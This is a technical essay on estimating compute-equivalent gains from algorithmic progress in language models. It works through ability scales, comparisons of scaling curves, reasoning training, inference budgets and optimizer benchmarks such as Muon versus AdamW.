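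### What the scale is still good for

Many uses of an ability scale don't require equal intervals, such as ranking models or finding an older model that matches a new one, as CAISI did for DeepSeek. Calculating a compute multiplier doesn't require them either, as long as the baseline curve reaches the ability of the model that uses the technique. Equal intervals matter when a developer extrapolates the baseline curve, averages gains across different levels of ability, or compares rates of progress in different years.

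The Rasch model partly solves the problem of units, because a given interval on its scale always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. CAISI can test whether 400 points mean ten times the odds on every task, as the Rasch model requires. On the ECI, which has no such common unit, ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Even a perfect Rasch scale would measure only the odds of solving benchmark tasks, and ten times the odds on mathematics questions doesn't make a model ten times better at mathematics.

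A scale can be useful even when its unit is a convention. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the scales for length and temperature also began with agreed reference points. Temperature scales proved useful because physical laws take a simple form on them. The best comparable argument for the logistic ability scale is that capability seems to rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, even though the fit doesn't use compute.

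### Anchoring the scale to task length

Another way to give the scale meaning is to relate it to something outside the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons, and found that

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85. On this formula the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. For the ECI, Epoch AI's FAQ gives a rough rule that 5 points corresponded to one doubling when the index was launched. Capability was a better predictor than most single benchmarks, which had a median R² of 0.62.

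Task length is easier to picture than an abstract score, but using it doesn't settle which scale's intervals represent equal differences in ability. The formula is another exponential transformation, like the change from C to e^C. METR's measurements are compatible with ability being proportional to either the time horizon or its logarithm. In the first case, any new model that more than doubled the previous longest time horizon would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress combined. In the second, each doubling is an equal step.

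### Anchoring the scale to people

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to the Rosetta Stone data as if they were AI models, using published human scores on the same benchmarks:

| People tested | Capability on the Rosetta Stone scale |
|---|---|
| Top performers | 4.53 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Average humans | 0.55 |

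The order is sensible, but only because the researchers first removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. Average humans had scores mainly on common-sense tests, which are easy for people but used to be hard for AI. The fit estimates difficulty from AI models' scores, so doing well on these tests greatly raised people's estimated ability. In linking terms, the scale is not population invariant between AI models and people. Most groups also have only two to four scores. The estimate for top performers depends on just two, both 90%, one on a mathematics test and the other on GeoBench.

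Romero and colleagues define the unit by people from the start. They rate tasks on 18 separate scales, such as reasoning and knowledge, where a task's level is

L = −log_B(p),

and p is the share of the world's population that could do it. If the base B is 10, one person in ten can do a task at level 1 and one in a hundred can do a task at level 2. Each step up the scale divides the share of people who succeed by the same factor, so the unit has a definite meaning that doesn't depend on which AI models exist.

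Estimating p is difficult because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start with results from school assessments and other tests of particular groups, then use a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, education and other characteristics. They checked the method by using it to predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's. The best versions had low errors, but this doesn't show that the estimates are right for people none of the tests covered.

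The scale also has an upper limit. With about 8 billion people and a base of 10, a task that only one person in the world can do is at level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no finite level. The two open conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled in FrontierMath Erdős were above that limit, at least until a solution existed.

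## Comparing scaling curves on the common scale

Benchmark scores bend as training compute grows, but the abilities estimated from them rise roughly in a straight line with its logarithm. For models built with one recipe, Ho and colleagues write

ability = b + k ln(compute).

The slope k is the ability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a tenfold increase adds 2.3k. The intercept b measures the quality of the recipe and is unrelated to the difficulty b of a test item. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed a similar model in 2024, in which a few ability components rise linearly with log compute within a model family. Ho and colleagues use a single ability.

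A technique can raise b, change k or do both. The compute multiplier N is a single number only if k stays the same.

### Parallel curves

If the technique raises b by Δb and leaves k alone, the two scaling curves are parallel lines. The baseline catches up when its extra compute adds as much ability as the technique does, which means k ln N = Δb, so

N = exp(Δb/k).

Compute does not appear in this formula, so N is the same at every scale. It does depend heavily on k. The table shows N for a gain of 0.30 units, a little over half a year of progress at the frontier, using three slopes that come from real model families:

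| Slope k | Ability added by ten times the compute | N for a gain of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 4.5 |
| 0.168 | 0.39 | 6.0 |
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 12 |

When k is small, compute adds little ability, so the same gain is worth more compute.

The safest way to check whether curves are parallel is to measure the horizontal distance between them, because the unit of the ability scale is a convention. Suppose the baseline has an ability of 1.0 and the technique 1.3 at one compute level, and they have 2.0 and 2.3 at a higher level. If we replace every ability by e^ability, the vertical gap becomes 0.95 at the lower level and 2.59 at the higher one, and neither curve is straight any more. But the baseline still needs six times the compute to catch up at both levels (with k = 0.168), because rescaling moves points only vertically.

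### Curves with different slopes

Now suppose the baseline has k = 0.168, the technique has k = 0.20, and the two curves meet at 10²² FLOP. From there to 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousandfold increase in compute, the technique gains 1.38 units and the baseline gains 1.16.

There are two ways to turn this gap into a multiplier. To gain 1.38 units, the baseline needs 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so N is 3.7 if the baseline has to catch up. To gain only 1.16 units, the technique needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so N is 3.0 if the technique may use less compute. In general, with slopes k₀ for the baseline and k₁ for the technique, and curves that meet at F₀,

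N (baseline catches up) = (F/F₀)^(k₁/k₀ − 1),

N (technique saves compute) = (F/F₀)^(1 − k₀/k₁).

| Compute F | N if the baseline catches up | N if the technique saves compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9.0 | 6.3 |

Both columns are horizontal distances between the same two lines, measured at different abilities. The first column uses the definition by Davidson and colleagues, as the earlier examples do. The second uses the definition by Gundlach and colleagues, a multiplier f(C) such that the new recipe with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. Developers can use either, as long as they state the amount of compute and which recipe used it.

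Small tests can mislead. Based on the first row, a developer who tried this technique only at 10²¹ FLOP would conclude that it wastes a third of the compute, and would probably drop it.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate of yearly progress

Ho and colleagues used the parallel-line model to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability falls. They estimated the slope, k, within families of models that share a recipe, to avoid attributing gains from better algorithms to compute. Only Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data. The average slope was 0.168.

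They then calculated b for every model with known training compute by subtracting k ln(compute) from its ability. Among models at the frontier of ability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. They left out distilled models because these learn from another model's outputs, and so benefit from compute that isn't counted in their own training total. With k at 0.168, the central estimate is that the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Across the three families, the estimated factor ranges from 1 to 50.

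| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |

The slope k matters so much because it enters the calculation twice. If frontier ability rises by g units a year while frontier compute grows G-fold, then b rises by g − k ln G, and the yearly multiplier is e^(g/k)/G. With a smaller k, more of the progress is attributed to algorithms, and each unit of that progress is equivalent to a larger multiple of compute. With g = 0.55 and G = 4.5, the three slopes in the table give yearly multipliers of 4.7, 3.5 and 22, close to the published figures. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 slope less than the others, but found no good reason to exclude it.

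Other ways of analysing the same data give quite different answers:

- Estimating k from all the models together gives a slope of 0.22 and a yearly multiplier of 2.7 (1.1–6.5). This slope is probably too high, because newer models have both more compute and better recipes, so compute gets credit for some of the recipes' gains.
- Following the models with the highest b, instead of those with the highest ability, gives 9 a year (3–40).
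- A regression on compute and release date together gives 20 (7–40).
- Comparing models of similar ability directly gives anything from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10.

Direct comparison is especially unreliable over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If compute requirements fell fivefold every month, they would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

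The estimate of 6 is higher than the roughly 3 a year found in other studies, but its range is too wide to contradict them. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the yearly multiplier is the same at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵, which Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test.

### Gains that grow with compute

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) made a similar assumption in its main model, which leaves out changes in the scaling exponents. This paper is the source of the estimate that the compute needed for a set performance halves every eight months, or by a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023. The researchers also fitted versions in which the exponents could change over time, but they estimated only small changes and judged this kind of progress negligible.

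Historical data can't easily settle the question because compute and algorithms improved together, so Gundlach and colleagues ran controlled experiments. They trained a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to older versions, and an LSTM, each at a range of small sizes. For each design they fitted L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain however much compute was used. If we define ability as −ln(L − 1.9), this becomes the straight-line model with slope k = α.

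The modern and retro transformers had exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, so their curves are almost parallel, and a single N describes the modern components fairly well. The LSTM's exponent was 0.067, so the transformer's compute advantage over it grew, from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one, and to about 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies N by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

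Most of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for 2023 comes from innovations whose value depends on scale. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the later practice of increasing model size and training data in equal proportion contributes another factor of 3.7. Changes whose value doesn't depend on scale contribute the remaining factor of 2.6. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold.

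The direction of this result is better supported than its magnitude, which rests on a long extrapolation from small models. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune transformers at every size but have published little on tuning LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did.

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress means little unless the baseline is named, because the choice of baseline can determine whether there is any measured progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The models' compute multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, a growth rate of zero.

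Multiplying separately measured gains can also overstate their combined effect. In the small-scale experiments, the product of the individual gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that a scale-free multiplier doesn't fit the history, and illustrates the opposite extreme with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T,

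where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 20 achieves nothing until compute grows too. The paper also suggests another reason for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because their compute was growing and those were the algorithms they needed. With fixed compute, they might have looked for different ones.

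How much this distorts a measured rate of progress depends on how often developers measure it. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design is worth 1.1 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times at 10²⁵. N grows by an average factor of 1.3 for each tenfold increase in compute, so a test at a tenth of the final compute would understate it only slightly. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare recipes every few months, at nearly the same scale, and concludes that the distortion is small. Only the companies can confirm this guess, and he asks them to publish the data.

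An experiment with small training budgets fits the idea that gains grow with compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest budget they tested, the newer data were worth 12.0 times the compute and the newer recipes 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. The figure in studies of larger models is about 3 times a year. Public recipes may also lag behind private ones, which could explain part of the difference.

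### Separating model size from other differences

Large and small models on a public leaderboard also differ in who built them and how. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences for more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models on six benchmarks. They used factor models, which explain the correlations between answers with a small number of underlying abilities. They chose a structure with one general ability that affects answers to every question and a separate ability for each benchmark.

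They also fitted a regression of scores on the logarithm of model size, in which the slope can differ between architectures, benchmarks, contributors and types of deployment. This amounts to a large test of whether the curves are parallel. They summarize it by a reliability,

R = β² / (β² + variance of the slopes),

where β is the average slope. For raw scores R was 0.53, which means that the slopes have a standard deviation of 94% of their average. In many settings, then, the effect of size could be close to zero or twice the average. For the general ability R was 0.97, which on the same formula is a standard deviation of 18%.

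This supports comparing scaling curves on an ability scale instead of on raw scores. But part of the contrast results from how the two are defined, because differences between benchmarks count as instability in the raw-score figure, while general ability is what the benchmarks have in common. Larger models also tended to score higher on some benchmarks and lower on others, which a general scale hides.

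The slope in this study is based on the number of parameters rather than training compute, so it is not an estimate of k. Two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of data. Differences linked to size accounted for about 40% of the variance in scores, and differences between contributors for about 9%. Many entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so they are not independent.

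### Pretraining loss as the scale

Developers can avoid linking benchmarks by using pretraining loss as the common scale. Every model is then tested on how well it predicts the same fixed body of text, which it did not see in training. This test has no answer key that could contain mistakes. Every token adds information, so small improvements are visible. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan adds that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

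Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of later training. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A multiplier based on loss would be close to 1 for this pair. The two models are 0.74 units apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, which is equivalent to about 80 times the compute at k = 0.168.

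Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress is not reflected in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models have the same perplexity (another way of expressing loss), ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or other data. It may not hold for closed models, whose developers could divide their effort differently between pretraining and later training.

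Loss is also a poor way to compare recipes that use different training data, because a model gets a lower loss on text that resembles what it trained on. So Patel and Han used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, even though it is noisier than loss.

#### OpenAI's loss data

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain's (2026) analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the 13 models' losses against release date. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

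That ratio is not a compute multiplier, because converting a fall in loss into compute requires the exponent α and the irreducible loss E for this particular text. If α is 0.1 and the loss starts 1.0 above E, a fall of 0.022 is worth 1.2 times the compute and a fall of 0.156 is worth 5.5 times. If the loss starts only 0.5 above E, the same falls are worth 1.6 and 42 times the compute. These figures combine the effects of more compute and better recipes, so the multiplier for the recipes alone would be smaller.

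The timing of the acceleration also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. OpenAI's losses show no such change until 2026, as one would expect if the earlier gains came from reinforcement learning.

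Why loss then fell so quickly is less clear. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of research at once. If so, the steep line reflects one company's backlog and is a bad guide to future progress. The ECI shows no matching break, possibly because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a hypothesis from METR reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sample of code is also small. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement, though the blog's author doubts it.

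### Tests to run before quoting one N

To test whether the curves are parallel, a developer can train several models with each recipe and fit

ability = b + k·x + t·(Δb + Δk·x),

where x is ln(compute) measured from the middle of the tested range, and t is 1 for models with the technique and 0 for the rest. The curves are parallel if Δk is zero. A result that is merely not significant proves little. With four models per recipe, evenly spaced from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, and a scatter of 0.05 units around each line, the standard error of Δk is 0.021. The difference between slopes of 0.168 and 0.20 would usually escape notice.

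It is better to report the interval for Δk and what it implies for N. Even if the estimate in this example is exactly zero, the 95% interval is about ±0.04. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the middle of the range, that interval alone makes N uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction. Covering four orders of magnitude instead of two would halve the standard error, as would training four models at each size.

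The two recipes' abilities also need to overlap, because N can be measured only at abilities that both have reached. If both recipes cover 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP and N is 6, the best baseline model matches a model with the technique at 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Comparisons with models that use the technique and more compute than that require extrapolating the baseline. If N were 100, the abilities would not overlap. A larger expected N therefore calls for larger baseline models or smaller models with the technique.

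The two sets of models also need some benchmarks in common. Otherwise an error in the link between the tests moves one whole curve and looks exactly like a change in b.

Finally, the developer should recalculate N with each model family left out in turn. For a gain of 0.30 units, N is 6 with all three LLaMA families, 4.8 without LLaMA 3.1, 7.4 without LLaMA 2, and 6.5 without the original LLaMA. These values are fairly similar, but all three families come from Meta, so the check cannot show whether another developer's models have a different slope.

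Trends over time need the same check. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the ECI frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Fitting one curve to the whole frontier would make two separate changes at two companies look like a single change across the industry.

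If the curves are not parallel, the developer can still report N at a stated compute, name the baseline, and say whether N shrinks or grows as compute increases. If N changes a lot when one model family is left out, the range across families is more informative than the average.

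## Re-examining published compute-equivalence claims

The reliability of a published multiplier depends on which models form the baseline curve, how well their developers trained them, and how far the technique's score lies from theirs. It also depends on the inference budget (the compute a model may spend on answering) and on whether N is similar at other scales and on other tests. Almost all the claims below compare both sides on the same test, so they don't need a link between benchmarks.

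### Techniques applied after pretraining: the 2023 survey

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* collected multipliers for more than a dozen techniques that improve a model after pretraining. Davidson and colleagues relied mostly on published pairs of models, a small one with the technique and a larger one without it, and ran no experiments. When a benchmark had several such pairs, they kept the one with the highest multiplier unless they had a specific reason to reject it. The table gives some of their results.

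| Technique | Comparison | N | Inference cost, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (putting solved examples in the prompt) | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters beats the 175-billion version on SuperGLUE, a language test | > 26 | 5 to 50 |
| Toolformer (training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | A 6.7-billion-parameter model beats GPT-3 on facts, arithmetic and dates | > 20 | 1 |
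| Chain of thought (prompting a model to reason step by step) | Gains more on two mathematics tests than a ninefold increase in the size of Google's PaLM model | > 9 | 10 |
| Verification (a second model picks the best of 100 solutions) | GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beats the 175-billion version on a mathematics test | > 26 | 200 |
| LATS (a program that has the model try, test and revise its work) | GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on HumanEval, a coding test | > 10 | 80 |
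| InstructGPT (fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions) | Human ratings of the answers | > 3,900 | 1 |

Davidson and colleagues concluded that most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, that some were worth more than a twentyfold increase, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Many of the larger models in these comparisons were trained on too little data for their size. The biggest GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, and the biggest PaLM on 1.4 per parameter. The usual rule for compute-optimal training is about 20 tokens per parameter, so even the multipliers that look like firm lower bounds are probably too high.

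For chain of thought, Davidson and colleagues checked this themselves with newer models that were probably better trained. They drew a line between the scores of a 52-billion-parameter model and a 175-billion-parameter one, then found where the smaller model's chain-of-thought score fell on it. On seven of eight datasets, N was between 1.2 and 2. The two models differ in size by a factor of 3.4, so these estimates are interpolated and the shape of the curve matters little. On the eighth dataset, a mathematics test called Aqua, the larger model scored lower than the smaller one when neither used chain of thought, so the method gave a meaningless 0.05. The other seven datasets involve less mathematics than the original ones, which explains part of the drop from 9.

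The most extreme figures come from extrapolation. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat PaLM with 540 billion, which gives N > 67. No direct comparison could have shown more, because the largest PaLM took 67 times the compute of the smallest. Extrapolating a straight line of score against log compute raised the estimate to 1,700, and to 1,200,000 when Minerva also generated many answers to each problem and submitted the most common one. The survey's summary lists "> 2000" for Minerva with this voting method on two mathematics benchmarks, but that number also comes from the extrapolation and is not a bound. On two easier benchmarks, extrapolation gave a multiplier of about 5 for the fine-tuning alone.

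The figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT is the product of two bounds, 30 for fine-tuning on human demonstrations and 130 for the reinforcement learning that followed. If that figure were right, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters would match a plain GPT-3 with about 5 trillion, a model nobody had trained. The test also favoured InstructGPT, because the reinforcement learning had optimized it for human ratings. On three standard language benchmarks, the estimate for InstructGPT was N > 130, but on many others it showed no gain.

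One of the smaller estimates holds up better. OpenAI trained verifiers for mathematics on either whether the final answer was right or whether each step was. Feedback on each step added about 8 points. With feedback on final answers alone, using a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, 8 of those 20 points are worth 200^(8/20), or 8.3 times the compute. If the 8 points take the smaller model from 52% to 60%, a logistic curve gives 7.3. Both verifiers chose from the same number of solutions, so the inference budgets matched. The main uncertainty is the factor of 200, because OpenAI had not published exact training compute.

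A multiplier that is sound for one benchmark may not apply to another. RETRO, a system that looks up similar text while it predicts the next token, was worth 43 times the compute on one dataset, 8 to 17 times on another and almost nothing on two more. Few-shot prompting was worth more than 26 times the compute on SuperGLUE but about 2 times on two other tests. Davidson and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their technique does well. Keeping only the pairing with the highest multiplier on each benchmark adds to that bias.

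The survey is good evidence that, in 2020–2023, techniques needing little compute could improve performance on selected tasks more than a several-fold increase in compute. Its numbers don't apply to current models, because developers already train them to follow instructions, reason step by step and use tools. A step-by-step prompt changes their results much less than it changed the original PaLM's.

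### Reasoning training

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought that the model writes before it answers. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how many times more pretraining compute would have given the same improvement. They fitted an S-curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on.

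On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its high reasoning setting was estimated to be worth about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, N was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Between the two mathematics tests, N was higher on Mock AIME for the GPT models but higher on MATH for the Claude models.

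The baseline curve is a weak point. It counts the gains from later GPT models' better recipes as gains from compute, which makes it too steep and N too low. The curve was also fitted to few models, and o1 scored far above GPT-4o, so the result depends heavily on the curve's upper part. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) offers some support for the curve's shape, finding that on GPQA Diamond, an S-curve through the best scores of frontier models with known compute was close to a more flexible curve. But that comparison covers several developers' models, and it can't confirm the shape beyond the strongest model.

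The pairs of models are partly guesswork too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements other than reasoning training. OpenAI may have built o3, o1's successor, on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. That uncertainty also affects the figure of about 80 that the common ability scale gives for GPT-4o and o3.

The biggest problem is that the two sides of the comparison used different amounts of inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplies the output by another 10 to 20. A gain equivalent to about 10 times the training compute therefore came with 20 to 60 times as much output per question.

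Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the extra thinking. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each share is a factor of about 3.2. The two contributions aren't fully separate, because the training probably enables the model to make good use of the extra tokens.

A central value of 10 is reasonable for mathematics and science questions with checkable answers, if the model is allowed to think at length. It doesn't apply to every task, since about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no gain from reasoning. Reasoning models did little better at guessing where a photo was taken or at writing fiction.

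### When extra inference looks like better training

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's scores rise when only the test conditions change. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models up to 30 million tokens per attempt on five main benchmarks. Models could submit answers repeatedly and could replace earlier work with a summary when their context window filled up.

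The table shows some of the average changes. The last column gives the compute multiplier a developer would report if they mistook that change for the effect of a new training technique, assuming the baseline rises 2 logits for each tenfold increase in training compute.

| Change in the test | Average score | Apparent N |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions): from 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 30% → 42% | 1.8 |
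| FrontierMath: from 1 million to 10 million tokens | 51% → 63% | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering): from 16 million to 30 million tokens | 67.0% → 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam: from one long run to ten shorter ones, with the same total tokens | 42% → 61% | 2.4 |

If the baseline rose only 1 logit per tenfold increase in compute, the four multipliers would be 3.3, 3.0, 1.0 and 5.8. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

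The last row shows that matching the number of tokens isn't enough. Ten short runs count as a success if any of them finds the right answer, but a user without an answer key wouldn't know which one to trust. In the other rows, too, a run counts as a success if any submission within it is correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

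The right budget for a comparison isn't obvious, because newer models tend to make better use of a large one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. Suppose a baseline and a new recipe both score 30% with a small budget, but 38% and 50% with a large one. On the curve that rises 2 logits per tenfold increase, N is 1 with the small budget and 1.8 with the large one. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, and a developer can report N the same way.

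A technique can also have a large training multiplier and still be a poor trade-off. DeepMind's AlphaCode generates many candidate programs for each problem and submits a few. In the 2023 survey, a version with 284 million parameters and a million candidates beat one with 8.7 billion parameters and a thousand candidates. The larger model used about 100 times as much training compute, so N for the extra candidates was above 100.

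But the smaller model used 33 times as much inference compute per problem. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so if each program is 500 tokens long, the smaller model uses an extra 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per problem. Its training took 6.5 × 10²² FLOP less than the larger model's, so after about 235,000 problems it has used more compute in total. The smaller model therefore saves a lot of compute in a single contest, but would use more than the larger one in a product with millions of users.

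### Optimizers and the value of a well-tuned baseline

Claims measured on pretraining loss need no answer key. They also avoid unequal inference budgets, because the model doesn't write an answer and so longer reasoning can't improve the result. The baseline still has to be well trained, and the multiplier may change with scale.

Optimizers show how much this matters. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's weights in response to its errors on each batch of training data. AdamW, the standard choice, adjusts the step for each weight separately, while Muon computes the step for each matrix of weights as a whole. If the averaged gradient is UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of each direction, Muon moves the weights along UVᵀ, so strong and weak directions get steps of about the same size.

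Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats the figure and names GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Adoption by several laboratories is good evidence that Muon helps, but not that it doubles compute efficiency.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) argues that many such claims come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Several earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. For a model with about 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as was claimed for the new optimizers.

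They compared 11 optimizers on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the three smaller sizes they tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until the loss stopped improving. For the largest size they predicted the best settings from the smaller runs. Then, for each model size, they fitted AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens D,

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β,

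and calculated how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival's final loss. Dividing that by the rival's own tokens gives the speed-up.

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.3–1.4 times at the smallest model size to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but this is an extrapolation to nearly six times the largest size tested.

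Wen and colleagues also found no benefit on ordinary benchmarks at 1.2 billion parameters, where AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten tests and Muon 67.0%. That comparison can't rule out a compute multiplier of 1.1. On a curve that rises 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that multiplier would add less than 2 points, and on one of the ten tests three optimizers' scores ranged from 81% to 85%.

#### Does Muon's advantage shrink with scale?

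Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimizer on a 190-million-parameter model, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small) by fixed rules as the model grew. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead used a scaling rule for Muon that works well for AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient at the largest size.

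Tuning matters so much because loss falls very slowly with compute, with an exponent α that may be as low as 0.05. At that exponent, a 2% change in loss corresponds to about a 40% change in estimated compute. A baseline whose loss is 2% too high because of poor tuning could therefore produce a multiplier of 1.4 even if the technique had no effect.

Qiu and colleagues make a good case that some of the decline came from Muon's settings. They checked that doubling or halving the learning rate and weight decay didn't help at larger sizes. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings at 1.2 billion parameters with a full search for AdamW, but don't describe one for Muon. The studies also differ in batch size and data per parameter, both of which affect the speed-up. Neither study supports a factor of 2. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needs 10–15% fewer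 tokens than AdamW, which is a multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2.

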